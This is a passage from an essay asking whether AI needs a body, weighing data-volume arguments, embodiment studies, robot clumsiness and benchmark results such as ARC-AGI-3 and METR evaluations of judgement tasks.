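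LeCun argues from the quantity of data that text alone can't lead to human-level AI. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Children born blind miss almost all of LeCun's 10^14 bytes, yet they learn to talk and reason, as do people born without hands. These cases make it hard to maintain that skilled hands are necessary for thought. They don't prove that a computer needs no body, because these people still have bodies, other senses, and brains that evolved in ancestors with hands.

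Language models have also learned more about the world from words than the dictionary problem suggests. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found they could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a model trained only on text. The people who wrote that text had bodies and had been to the places, so the model learned its geography indirectly, from their experience.

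Second-hand experience has limits roughly where Brooks would expect them. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The models came closest to people on properties unrelated to the senses, did worse on sensory ones, and did worst on how much a word involves moving parts of the body. Models also trained on images came closer on visual properties. The models date from about 2023, and ratings are a weak test of understanding, but the pattern suggests that text conveys least about bodily movement, which is what a robot has to do.

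The best current models still misread positions and directions in pictures that people find easy. This may be because they have never moved through a room, or because they learned mainly from text and had too little training on pictures. The weakness affects some desk jobs, such as checking an engineering drawing, so leaving out physical work doesn't remove every obstacle connected with the physical world. But the same models can do research-level mathematics, so if intelligence depends on having a body, it does so only partly.

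### What clumsiness reveals

If robots' clumsiness reveals a general defect in AI, the most plausible one is that AI learns poorly from few examples. People learn to use a new tool in minutes, while a robot may need hours of recordings. But robots would probably be clumsy today even with an excellent learning method, because recordings and good robot hands are scarce.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a general defect of this kind exists. Suppose also that robots would certainly be clumsy today if it did, and would have a 90% chance of being clumsy for the other reasons if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.11, so seeing a clumsy robot raises the probability of the defect from 50% to 53%.

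A test of quick learning that needs no hands is more informative. In ARC-AGI-3, a system enters an unfamiliar digital environment without instructions and has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning between requests, so much of the apparent weakness in learning came from the software discarding that reasoning. It also took fewer actions than the median human. If such a result is four times as likely without the defect as with it, the probability of the defect falls from 53% to 22%. The ratio and probabilities are illustrative, and a small digital environment where retrying is easy is less demanding than a kitchen.

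Astra had needed an enormous amount of training before it could learn that fast, so a defect is more plausible here. Current methods may be inefficient at learning everything, but this may be noticeable only where data is scarce. Text is plentiful, and a computer can check any number of programs and proofs. For a physical task like peeling an orange, there is little data, and a computer can't check attempts on that scale.

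Some mental work has the same problem. Choosing a research direction gives little feedback, and it may take years to arrive. METR included such tasks in its November update, and the models did much worse on them than on coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on robot hands may therefore be a better guide to progress in judgement than in mathematics. But judgement is improving too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".
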